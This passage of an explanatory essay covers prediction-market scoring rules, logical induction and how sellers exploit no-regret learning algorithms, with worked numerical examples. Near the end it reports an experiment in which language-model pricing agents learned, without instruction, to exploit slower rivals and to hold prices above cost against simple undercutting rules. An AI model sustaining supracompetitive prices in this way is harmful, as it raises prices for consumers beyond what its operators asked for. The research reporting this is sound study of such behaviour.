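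The same argument limits how much each trader can gain after it joins. If the *k*th trader on the list never risks more than *b* dollars, its gain stays below 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars. This limit is $98,304 for the tenth trader risking $5, and about $7.6 × 10³⁰ for the hundredth trader risking $1. Such limits protect a market with unlimited funds, but a real bookmaker could go bankrupt long before reaching them.

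Conversely, *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* shows that any prices that meet the criterion can be represented as a market of all the efficiently computable traders and one more participant, who balances their trades and has bounded losses.

### What the prices look like in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every statement converges. Suppose a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high. The trader would gain at least 20 cents per cycle and never risk more than 40 cents, so it would exploit the market.

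Similar traders force the limiting prices to obey the laws of probability. The price of every theorem approaches $1 and the price of every refutable statement approaches $0. If two statements cannot both be true, the price of "one or the other" approaches the sum of their separate prices. A pair of bets like the two on rain therefore cannot stay overpriced by any fixed margin.

The prices can also become accurate before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. For each input *n*, running the program would prove the statement that it outputs one of those numbers, perhaps after millions of years. The market's price for the *n*th statement on day *n* still approaches $1, because otherwise a trader could keep buying such statements cheaply and wait for the proofs. If no method as fast as the market can predict distant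 decimal digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

### A market maker with a fixed maximum loss

Some automated market makers have a loss limit that is small and known in advance. The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule is the best-known example. For an event with two outcomes, let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the numbers of shares sold so far in each. The market maker keeps track of

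*C* = *b* × ln(*e*^(*q*₁/*b*) + *e*^(*q*₂/*b*))

and charges each trader the increase in *C* that its purchase causes. The price of the next small fraction of a share in the first outcome is

*e*^(*q*₁/*b*) / (*e*^(*q*₁/*b*) + *e*^(*q*₂/*b*))

which starts at 0.5 and rises as traders buy. The number *b* determines how many shares it takes to move the price.

With *b* = 100, a trader who knows that the first outcome will happen can make the following profits:

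| Trader raises the price to | Shares bought | Amount paid | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 219.7 | $160.94 | $58.78 |
| 0.99 | 459.5 | $391.20 | $68.31 |
| 0.999 | 690.7 | $621.46 | $69.21 |

The profit approaches 100 × ln 2, or about $69.31, but never reaches it, and several traders together cannot take more than that. As *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) explains, a trader who moves the price of the true outcome from *p* to *p*′ gains *b* × ln(*p*′/*p*), and a trader who lowers that price loses money by the same formula. If one trader raises the price from 0.5 to 0.9 and another lowers it to 0.6, the first gains $58.78 and the second loses $40.55. The market maker pays the difference of $18.23, the same amount it would pay a single trader who moved the price from 0.5 to 0.6.

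This price formula is the exponential-weights rule from the previous section, with the number of shares sold replacing past payoffs. *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (2010) notes that the market maker pays most when its final prices are close to the truth. One can therefore regard its loss as the cost of information.

Unlike the guarantee for logical induction, this limit holds against every trader. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) points out that it holds even if the traders are perfectly informed. But the limit covers only one event. A market maker that opens a new market every day can lose almost $69 each time to traders who always know the answer, so its average daily loss may never shrink.

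Combining the questions into one market does not reduce the maximum loss. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the maximum loss for *n* outcomes as *b* × ln *n*. With *b* = $100, a single market on every combination of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes and a maximum loss of $6,931, the same as the total for 100 separate markets.

Lowering *b* reduces the maximum loss but makes each trade move the prices more. With *b* = 10, traders can take at most $6.93, but buying 22 shares raises the price from 0.5 to 0.9. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2007) shows that other designs cannot remove this trade-off. Among designs with the same maximum loss, some keep prices steadier when the outcomes look equally likely and others when one outcome looks nearly certain, but none keeps them steadier at every price.

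### Slower traders and unknown delays

Logical induction does not protect against traders with more computing time than those on its list. Suppose half the statements in a series are true, but identifying them takes more computing time than the market uses. The market learns to price each statement at about 50 cents. A slower trader that can work out the answers before the theorem prover publishes them buys only the true statements and gains about 50 cents on each, for as long as the series continues. A designer can choose a different class of traders. For example, a market that lists only traders whose computing time grows in proportion to *n* is faster to run but recognises fewer patterns.

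Even for traders on the list, logical induction gives no useful estimate of how long bad prices can last. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can name, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. If such a program existed, one could find out whether any given statement is provable by running two searches at once:

1. Look for a proof. If the statement is provable, this search succeeds.
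2. Look for a margin and a day after the named one on which the price is still too low. If the statement is not provable, its limiting price is below $1, so this search succeeds.

One of the searches always ends, so the method would always correctly decide what is provable, which no program can do for a theory rich enough to describe computer programs. By contrast, a designer who uses exponential weights can calculate in advance the largest possible shortfall for any number of rounds.

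### From prices to actions

An agent could try to choose its actions by asking a logical inductor how well each would turn out. To estimate the chance that taking $10 would turn out well, it would divide the price of "I take the $10 and it turns out well" by the price of "I take the $10". If the agent almost never takes the $10, both prices are close to zero. Suppose the price of "I take the $10" is 0.1 cents. The estimate is then 90% if the other price is 0.09 cents, and 10% if it is 0.01 cents. Those two prices are only 0.08 cents apart, so a trader gains very little by correcting the error. In the earlier choice between $5 and $10, this lets one rich trader keep the agent on the $5 indefinitely.

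Even with accurate prices, an agent can make choices that lower its average payoff. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and then takes either $5 or $10. After heads, it also receives $100 if a reliable predictor, who has not seen the coin, expects that it would have taken $5 after tails. An agent that takes $5 after tails and $10 after heads averages ($5 + $110)/2 = $57.50. But an agent that compares payoffs only after seeing the coin takes $10 either way. After tails, it can no longer get the $100, and after heads, its choice cannot change what it would have done after tails. It averages $10, although all its estimates were correct.

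An agent with ordinary probabilities could avoid this by choosing a complete plan using the probabilities it held before the coin landed. Nobody knows how to do the same with a logical inductor, which has no fixed original beliefs about mathematics to go back to.

Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that makes random or random-looking choices so that it tries every action. They also ask whether a stronger version of the BRIA criterion could make an agent's estimates consistent with one another, as a logical inductor's prices are in the limit.

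## How sellers take a learner's gains without breaking its guarantee

A learner that has vanishing regret and can always refuse to trade earns at least as much in the long run as it would by always refusing. A good trade can leave it much better off than that, but the guarantee does not cover the extra gain. Suppose a buyer values an item at $1 and the seller has no use for it. The buyer does better than refusing whether it pays one cent or 99 cents, and the seller gains at either price.

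Every buyer leaves some of this gain to the seller, so a fairer test is whether a seller can take more from a learner than it could with one fixed strategy, such as a constant price. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that the seller cannot if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same total, as they do when only money changes hands. The schemes below work because the two sides have a gain to divide.

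### Free first, expensive later

A mean-based learner almost always picks an option whose total payoff so far is at or near the highest. Formally, over *T* rounds, if one option's total is more than γ*T* below another's, the learner picks the lower option with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as *T* grows. With *T* = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, any option more than 100 units behind has at most a 1% chance of being picked. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term and showed that common versions of exponential weights and EXP3 are mean-based.

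In their example, a seller offers the same buyer one item per round. The item's value to the buyer is drawn afresh each round: $0.25 with probability 1/2, $0.50 with probability 1/4 and $1 with probability 1/4, for an average of $0.50. The buyer knows the current value before it bids and keeps a separate tally for each value.

With a fixed price, the seller earns at most $0.25 a round on average. Every buyer would pay $0.25, half would pay $0.50 and a quarter would pay $1, so all three prices bring in the same amount. That is $300 over 1,200 rounds, or *T*/4 over *T* rounds.

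The seller can do better by changing the price over time. In each round, the buyer can bid 0, getting and paying nothing, or bid 1 and get the item at a price it learns only afterwards. The price is zero for the first 600 rounds and $1 for the last 600.

A mean-based buyer keeps bidding 1 until the average price over all rounds so far reaches its value, because until then its total gain from bidding 1 is positive. After *t* rounds that average is (*t* − 600)/*t* dollars, so it reaches 25 cents at round 800 and 50 cents at round 1,200.

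| Value | Expected rounds with this value | Gain while the item is free | Purchases at $1 | Gain or loss on those purchases | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 600 | $75 | 100 | −$75 | $0 |
| $0.50 | 300 | $75 | 150 | −$75 | $0 |
| $1.00 | 300 | $150 | 150 | $0 | $150 |

The seller makes 400 sales at $1 and earns $400, or *T*/3. The buyer pays for the free items later because their value stays in its tally, so bidding still scores well long after the price has risen.

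Braverman and colleagues refine the scheme by adding more options, each free at first and overpriced later. They time the price changes so that the buyer takes the item in every round but ends with almost no gain, whatever its values for the item. The seller's revenue then approaches the item's full value to the buyer, which is *T*/2, or $600 in the example. The seller can fix the whole schedule in advance without knowing how likely each value is.

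In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) extended this to any number of mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. They also explain that the seller cannot take more than this, because buyers who can always bid 0 do not lose on average, so revenue cannot exceed the value of what they receive. The seller therefore takes all of the buyers' gains above what the guarantee secures, without breaking it.

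These schemes work by getting the buyer to bid more than the item is worth to it. A buyer that never bids above its value is safer, but the seller can still earn more than the fixed price would bring. In Braverman and colleagues' version, a bid of $0.50 always wins and costs $0.50. A bid of $0.25 wins nothing for the first 400 rounds, and after that wins the item for $0.25. When the item is worth $0.50, the buyer switches to the lower bid as soon as it starts winning. When the item is worth $1, the higher bid has by then gained 50 cents a round for 400 rounds. The lower bid then gains 75 cents a round but doesn't catch up until round 1,200, so the buyer keeps paying $0.50 instead of $0.25 until the end. The seller earns $350.

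### Why the buyer has no regret

The buyer has zero regret at every value. Regret compares what the buyer earned at a given value with what it would have earned there by always bidding 0 or always bidding 1. At a value of $0.25, the buyer nets $0. Always bidding 0 would also have netted $0, and always bidding 1 would have lost $150. At $0.50, the buyer and both fixed options net $0. At $1, always bidding 1 would have earned $150, the same as the buyer earned.

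A buyer that took the free items and then stopped would have gained $300 instead of $150. Ordinary regret doesn't compare the buyer with that plan because the plan changes partway through. A designer could defeat this schedule by adding "bid 1 until round 600, then bid 0" to the buyer's list of options, but would have to predict when the seller would raise the price.

Braverman and colleagues accept that a more thoughtful learner can do better than one that repeatedly pays $1 for something worth 50 cents, but they point out that the mistake is obvious only to someone who knows the seller's plan. A buyer that has had 600 free items and then pays $1 twenty times cannot tell whether the high price is permanent or temporary. This is a good defence of the buyer at round 620, but it is weak by round 1,100. Their more important point is that most standard no-regret algorithms behave this way, so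 a designer who uses one without changing it gets the same weakness.

### A game in two phases

The weakness is not peculiar to selling. Deng and colleagues constructed a small game in which one player, the leader, exploits a mean-based learner without any prices or private values. Hartline presents it with these payoffs, the leader's first and the learner's second, where ε is a small positive number:

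| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Right always pays the learner 0, so it serves as the safe option.

Suppose first that the leader commits to one strategy, which may be a random mix of Up and Down, and the learner plays its best response. The most the leader can earn per round this way is called the Stackelberg value, and here it is 0. If the leader plays Down more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the leader loses 2. If the leader plays Up at least half the time, it earns 0 when the learner plays Left and at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right.

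Against a mean-based learner, the leader plays Up for the first half of the game and Down for the second. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, each option's running total for the learner is roughly as follows.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's choice from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Game over |

In the last 450 rounds, the leader plays Down and the learner plays Right, which gives the leader 2 each round. The leader earns 900 in total, or 0.9 per round over the whole game. Mid would have earned the learner 1 in each of those 450 rounds, but Mid's losses from the first half keep its total below zero until the end. The learner finishes with 0, the same as the best fixed option would have earned.

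A learner that forgets the past more quickly would escape this trap, but learners that adapt quickly can still be exploited in other games. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) gives a game with three options on each side and simulates a learner that uses gradient descent, shifting probability each round towards the options that have just paid best. For each of the leader's three moves, a different option pays the learner 1, and the other two pay ½ and 0. Whenever the learner puts all its probability on one option, the leader switches moves. This keeps the learner shifting between options, and the leader's total gain above the Stackelberg value grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

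A leader needs some knowledge of the learner to do this. It can steer a mean-based learner by the running totals, which nearly determine the learner's next choice. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) finds that a leader who knows only that the learner's regret vanishes, and not its payoffs, cannot in general learn to steer it even to the Stackelberg outcome. A computer can find the best fixed commitment in polynomial time, but *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that finding the best full sequence of moves against a given learner is computationally hard. These limits may deter a casual exploiter, but a scheme can be good without being the best, and the free-then-expensive schedule takes no computation.

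### Swap regret

The learner in the two-phase game could have noticed its mistake by looking only at the rounds in which it played Right. Mid would have earned 450 more in those rounds. Swap regret measures this kind of missed gain. It is the most a learner could have gained by replacing, throughout, each option it took with some fixed alternative:

swap regret per round = (1/*n*) × max_f Σ [*u*ₜ(*f*(*c*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*c*ₜ)]

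Here *c*ₜ is the option the learner took in round *t*, *u*ₜ gives each option's payoff, and *f* is a rule that assigns a replacement to each option. For example, *f* might replace Right with Mid and leave the other options unchanged. Ordinary regret allows only rules that replace every option with the same single option, so it is never larger than swap regret. In the two-phase game, the ordinary regret is 0 and the swap regret is 0.45 per round.

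Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one whose swap regret vanishes. Their method runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each option. Copy A handles the rounds in which the learner takes option A, and it outputs probabilities for what to do instead. The learner chooses probabilities that stay the same when each option is replaced according to its copy's output. If copy A outputs 90% for A and 10% for B, and copy B outputs 30% for A and 70% for B, the learner takes A with probability 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Each copy has low regret on its share of the rounds, so the learner has low regret about every replacement.

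In the two-phase game, the copy responsible for Right has almost no history when the learner first switches to Right. Mid earns the learner 1 against Down, so the copy soon recommends Mid, and the leader then loses 2 a round.

Deng and colleagues proved that no leader can do better than the Stackelberg value, in the limit, against a learner whose swap regret vanishes. The idea of the proof is to sort the rounds by what the learner did:

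1. Take all the rounds in which the learner chose some option *b*. Over those rounds, the leader played its moves in certain proportions.
2. If the learner has no swap regret, no other option would have paid more in those rounds. So *b* is a best response to a leader who mixes its moves in those proportions.
3. The leader's average over those rounds is therefore no more than it could earn by committing to that mix, with ties broken in its favour. By definition, this is at most the Stackelberg value *V*.
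4. The same is true for every other option the learner chose, so the leader's average over the whole game is at most *V*.

In practice, the swap regret is small but not zero. Hartline shows that if it is *r* per round, the leader earns at most *V* + *Cr*, where the constant *C* depends on the game.

That constant can be huge, in which case the protection takes effect very late. In Hartline's example, the leader gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets ε if the leader plays Up and the learner plays Right, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because any chance of Up makes Right the better response. But the learner loses only ε by playing Left against Up, so a swap regret of *r* lets the leader earn *r*/ε. For a learner with *k* options, the best version of Blum and Mansour's method that Hartline describes keeps swap regret below 2√(*k* ln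 *k*/*n*) per round after *n* rounds. With two options and ε = 0.01, the resulting limit on the leader's earnings doesn't drop below 1 per round, the most the leader could earn anyway, until about 55,000 rounds have passed. It takes about 5.5 million rounds to reach 0.1. The learner loses at most 0.01 per round, so the delay matters mainly to anyone who wants to limit the leader's gains.

Any learner that doesn't guarantee low swap regret can be exploited in some game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that if an opponent can drive a learner's total swap regret to *R*, there is a game in which a leader earns *R*/2 more than the Stackelberg value would give it. This game may be unusual, since the leader needs 2ᴺ options against a learner with *N*.

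### Buyers with private values

With only two options, vanishing regret implies vanishing swap regret. There are only three ways to replace the learner's choices: make them all A, make them all B, or exchange A and B. The gain from the exchange is the sum of the other two gains, so it vanishes if they do.

The buyer in the pricing example is exploited even though it has only two options, because the seller does not know its value. The buyer's swap regret is zero at each value, but it would have gained by behaving as if its value were lower. When the item is worth $0.50, a buyer that acted as it does at $0.25 would have stopped at round 800 and kept a net gain of $50 instead of nothing.

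Braverman and colleagues built this comparison into a learning rule. Their buyer has low regret towards every fixed bid and towards the way it would have played with each lower value, so on average it would not have gained by acting as if it valued the item less. A one-off sale that gives buyers no reason to lie about their value must meet the same condition, and such a sale can earn the seller at most the revenue from the best fixed price. Against this buyer, the seller's revenue per round above that amount therefore goes to zero.

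Low swap regret is also not enough in general when players have private information or move in turns. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that identifies a stronger measure, profile swap regret. For a broad class of games, a learner is safe from manipulation exactly when this measure vanishes, and efficient algorithms can make it vanish.

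Simpler rules work in some auctions. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) studies repeated first-price auctions, where the winner pays its bid. It calls a bidding rule strategically robust if the seller cannot extract more on average than the best one-off sale would bring. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) credits a 2024 paper with showing that gradient descent is strategically robust if the buyer chooses its bids by quantile, which is the rank of its current value among the values it might have had. Both 2026 papers extend the result to a wide class of no-regret algorithms, so the buyer's protection depends more on how it describes its choices than on which algorithm it runs.

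### Several learners at once

A marketplace owner may face many learning sellers at once. Collina and colleagues showed that a group of learners can be manipulated even when each has vanishing swap regret.

In one example, a leader and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 by matching the leader, and the leader earns 1 when the two learners differ. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method with exponential weights. They see the same history, so they choose 1 with the same probability *p*, but they make their random choices independently. They therefore differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of ½ when *p* is ½.

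If the leader alternates between 0 and 1, neither number ever gets ahead by more than one round. The learners stay close to *p* = ½, and the leader's average approaches ½. A leader who commits to a fixed mix does worse, even with a fair coin, because chance puts one number ahead and both learners lean towards it. The proof guarantees a gap of only about 0.00001 per round, but the gap does not shrink as the game goes on. The learners do no worse than against the fair coin, since they match the leader about half the time in both cases. The example therefore disproves a general claim, but it is not evidence of a large danger.

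Learners can protect themselves jointly if they follow a common protocol. In Collina and colleagues' construction, every learner runs the same calculation on the leader's past moves, so they need no private communication or shared random numbers. In each round they compute a Nash equilibrium of an invented game, which is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. In this game the learners keep their real payoffs, but the leader's payoff measures how far past play has drifted from a set of target outcomes. The distance from the targets shrinks at least as fast as √(2/*T*), where *T* is the number of rounds. With a further adjustment, the leader gains nothing in the limit by varying its strategy, and each learner's swap regret vanishes. A learner who suspects that another has left the protocol can switch to protecting itself alone.

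The protocol's drawback is that it has to compute an equilibrium in every round, and Collina and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this. They take an arbitrary game between two learners and add a leader who can bet, each round, on how much either learner would gain by switching to another option. The leader profits unless the learners are already close to a Nash equilibrium, so any pair of algorithms that soon stops the leader from profiting has found an approximate equilibrium. Computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can do this for every game, so joint protection is likely to be slow in the worst case. Particular games may be easier. For example, Braverman and colleagues' protected rule for a single buyer also works when every bidder in an auction uses it.

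Having several opponents can also hurt the leader. Under mild conditions, a leader facing one no-regret learner can always earn nearly its Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two such learners in which the leader earns less than its Stackelberg value.

### Real bidders and working software

Advertisers on search engines bid in the same auctions many times a day, often through software. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015), by Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos, examined Bing advertisers who changed their bids frequently, some several times an hour.

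An outsider can see the bids but not what a click is worth to the advertiser, so the method looks for values that would make the bids sensible. Suppose an advertiser won 50 clicks in 100 auctions for $20. A higher fixed bid would have won 70 clicks for $34, and a lower one 30 clicks for $9. The higher bid would have cost 70 cents per extra click, and the lower bid would have saved 55 cents per lost click. If a click is worth between 55 and 70 cents, the advertiser has no regret about either alternative. If no value eliminates regret, the analyst chooses the one that leaves the least.

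Braverman and colleagues summarise the finding as largely consistent with no-regret learning, because for most of the bidders, some value per click makes their regret low. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) applied the same kind of test but found many bidders whose regret was high relative to their value, even at the value most favourable to them. Even low regret would not show that a bidder is mean-based. As Cai and colleagues note, the Bing study does not identify which algorithms the advertisers used, so we cannot infer from it how many of them a free-then-expensive scheme would work on.

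Search engines could run such a scheme because, as Braverman and colleagues point out, they rarely publish how they set minimum prices. An advertiser that is the only bidder for its own company's name may still face a seller that adjusts the minimum price in response to the advertiser's past bids.

The closest recent experiment with working software had rival sellers competing with each other, not a seller luring a buyer. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had language models compete on price with standard learning algorithms in a simulated market where the cheaper seller takes all the demand. In the main design, the model received a summary of the market's history and its own earlier notes. Every 25 periods it assigned probabilities to possible prices, and the system used them to draw the model's prices until the next update.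 The prompts did not tell the model to keep prices high.

The language models earned more than the standard learners over the experiment, mainly by undercutting them while the learners were still exploring high prices. To see how long that phase lasts, Bichler and colleagues ran seven standard algorithms against one another in all 28 pairings, with ten runs of up to ten million periods each. The market settled near the competitive price within 10,000 periods when both algorithms could work out what every price would have earned, but took a median of 600,000 periods when neither could. The language models' advantage largely disappeared against the better-informed algorithms.

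These profits came from the learners' slowness, which would stop mattering in a long enough run, whereas the free-then-expensive scheme works however long the game is. But the language models learned to exploit that slowness without anyone designing a scheme for them. Against simple rules that just undercut the last price, they also learned to post a high price for the rules to follow, which kept both sellers' prices well above cost.

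### When being manipulable helps

Braverman and colleagues ask whether a buyer could ever gain from using an exploitable learning rule. In their example, the free-then-expensive scheme leaves the buyer with $150 over 1,200 rounds. A fixed price of $0.25 would leave it with $300, $0.50 with $150, and $1 with nothing. The seller earns the same from all three prices, so whether the scheme hurts the buyer depends on which price it replaces.

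The tie breaks if the item is instead worth $1 with probability 0.26, $0.50 with probability 0.25 and $0.25 with probability 0.49. The best fixed price is then $1, which earns the seller $312 and leaves the buyer with no gain. A buyer protected by Braverman and colleagues' rule would face that price. Now take a mean-based buyer that never bids above its value.

| | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
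| Fixed price of $1 | $312 | $0 |
| Falling price, against a mean-based buyer | $354 | $206 |

The falling price is the schedule from earlier, with the $0.25 bid starting to win after 400 rounds. By Braverman and colleagues' formula for such buyers, it is also the seller's most profitable scheme. So both sides do better because the buyer can be manipulated. The seller lets it buy when its value is low, where a fixed price of $1 would have shut it out, and recovers the money by overcharging it when its value is high.

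This depends on the buyer refusing to bid above its value. Otherwise, the seller could use the refined scheme and leave the buyer with almost nothing. More generally, a standard algorithm is not always a safe choice. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) reports that exponential weights is Pareto-dominated in some games, meaning that another learning rule does at least as well against every kind of opponent and better against some.
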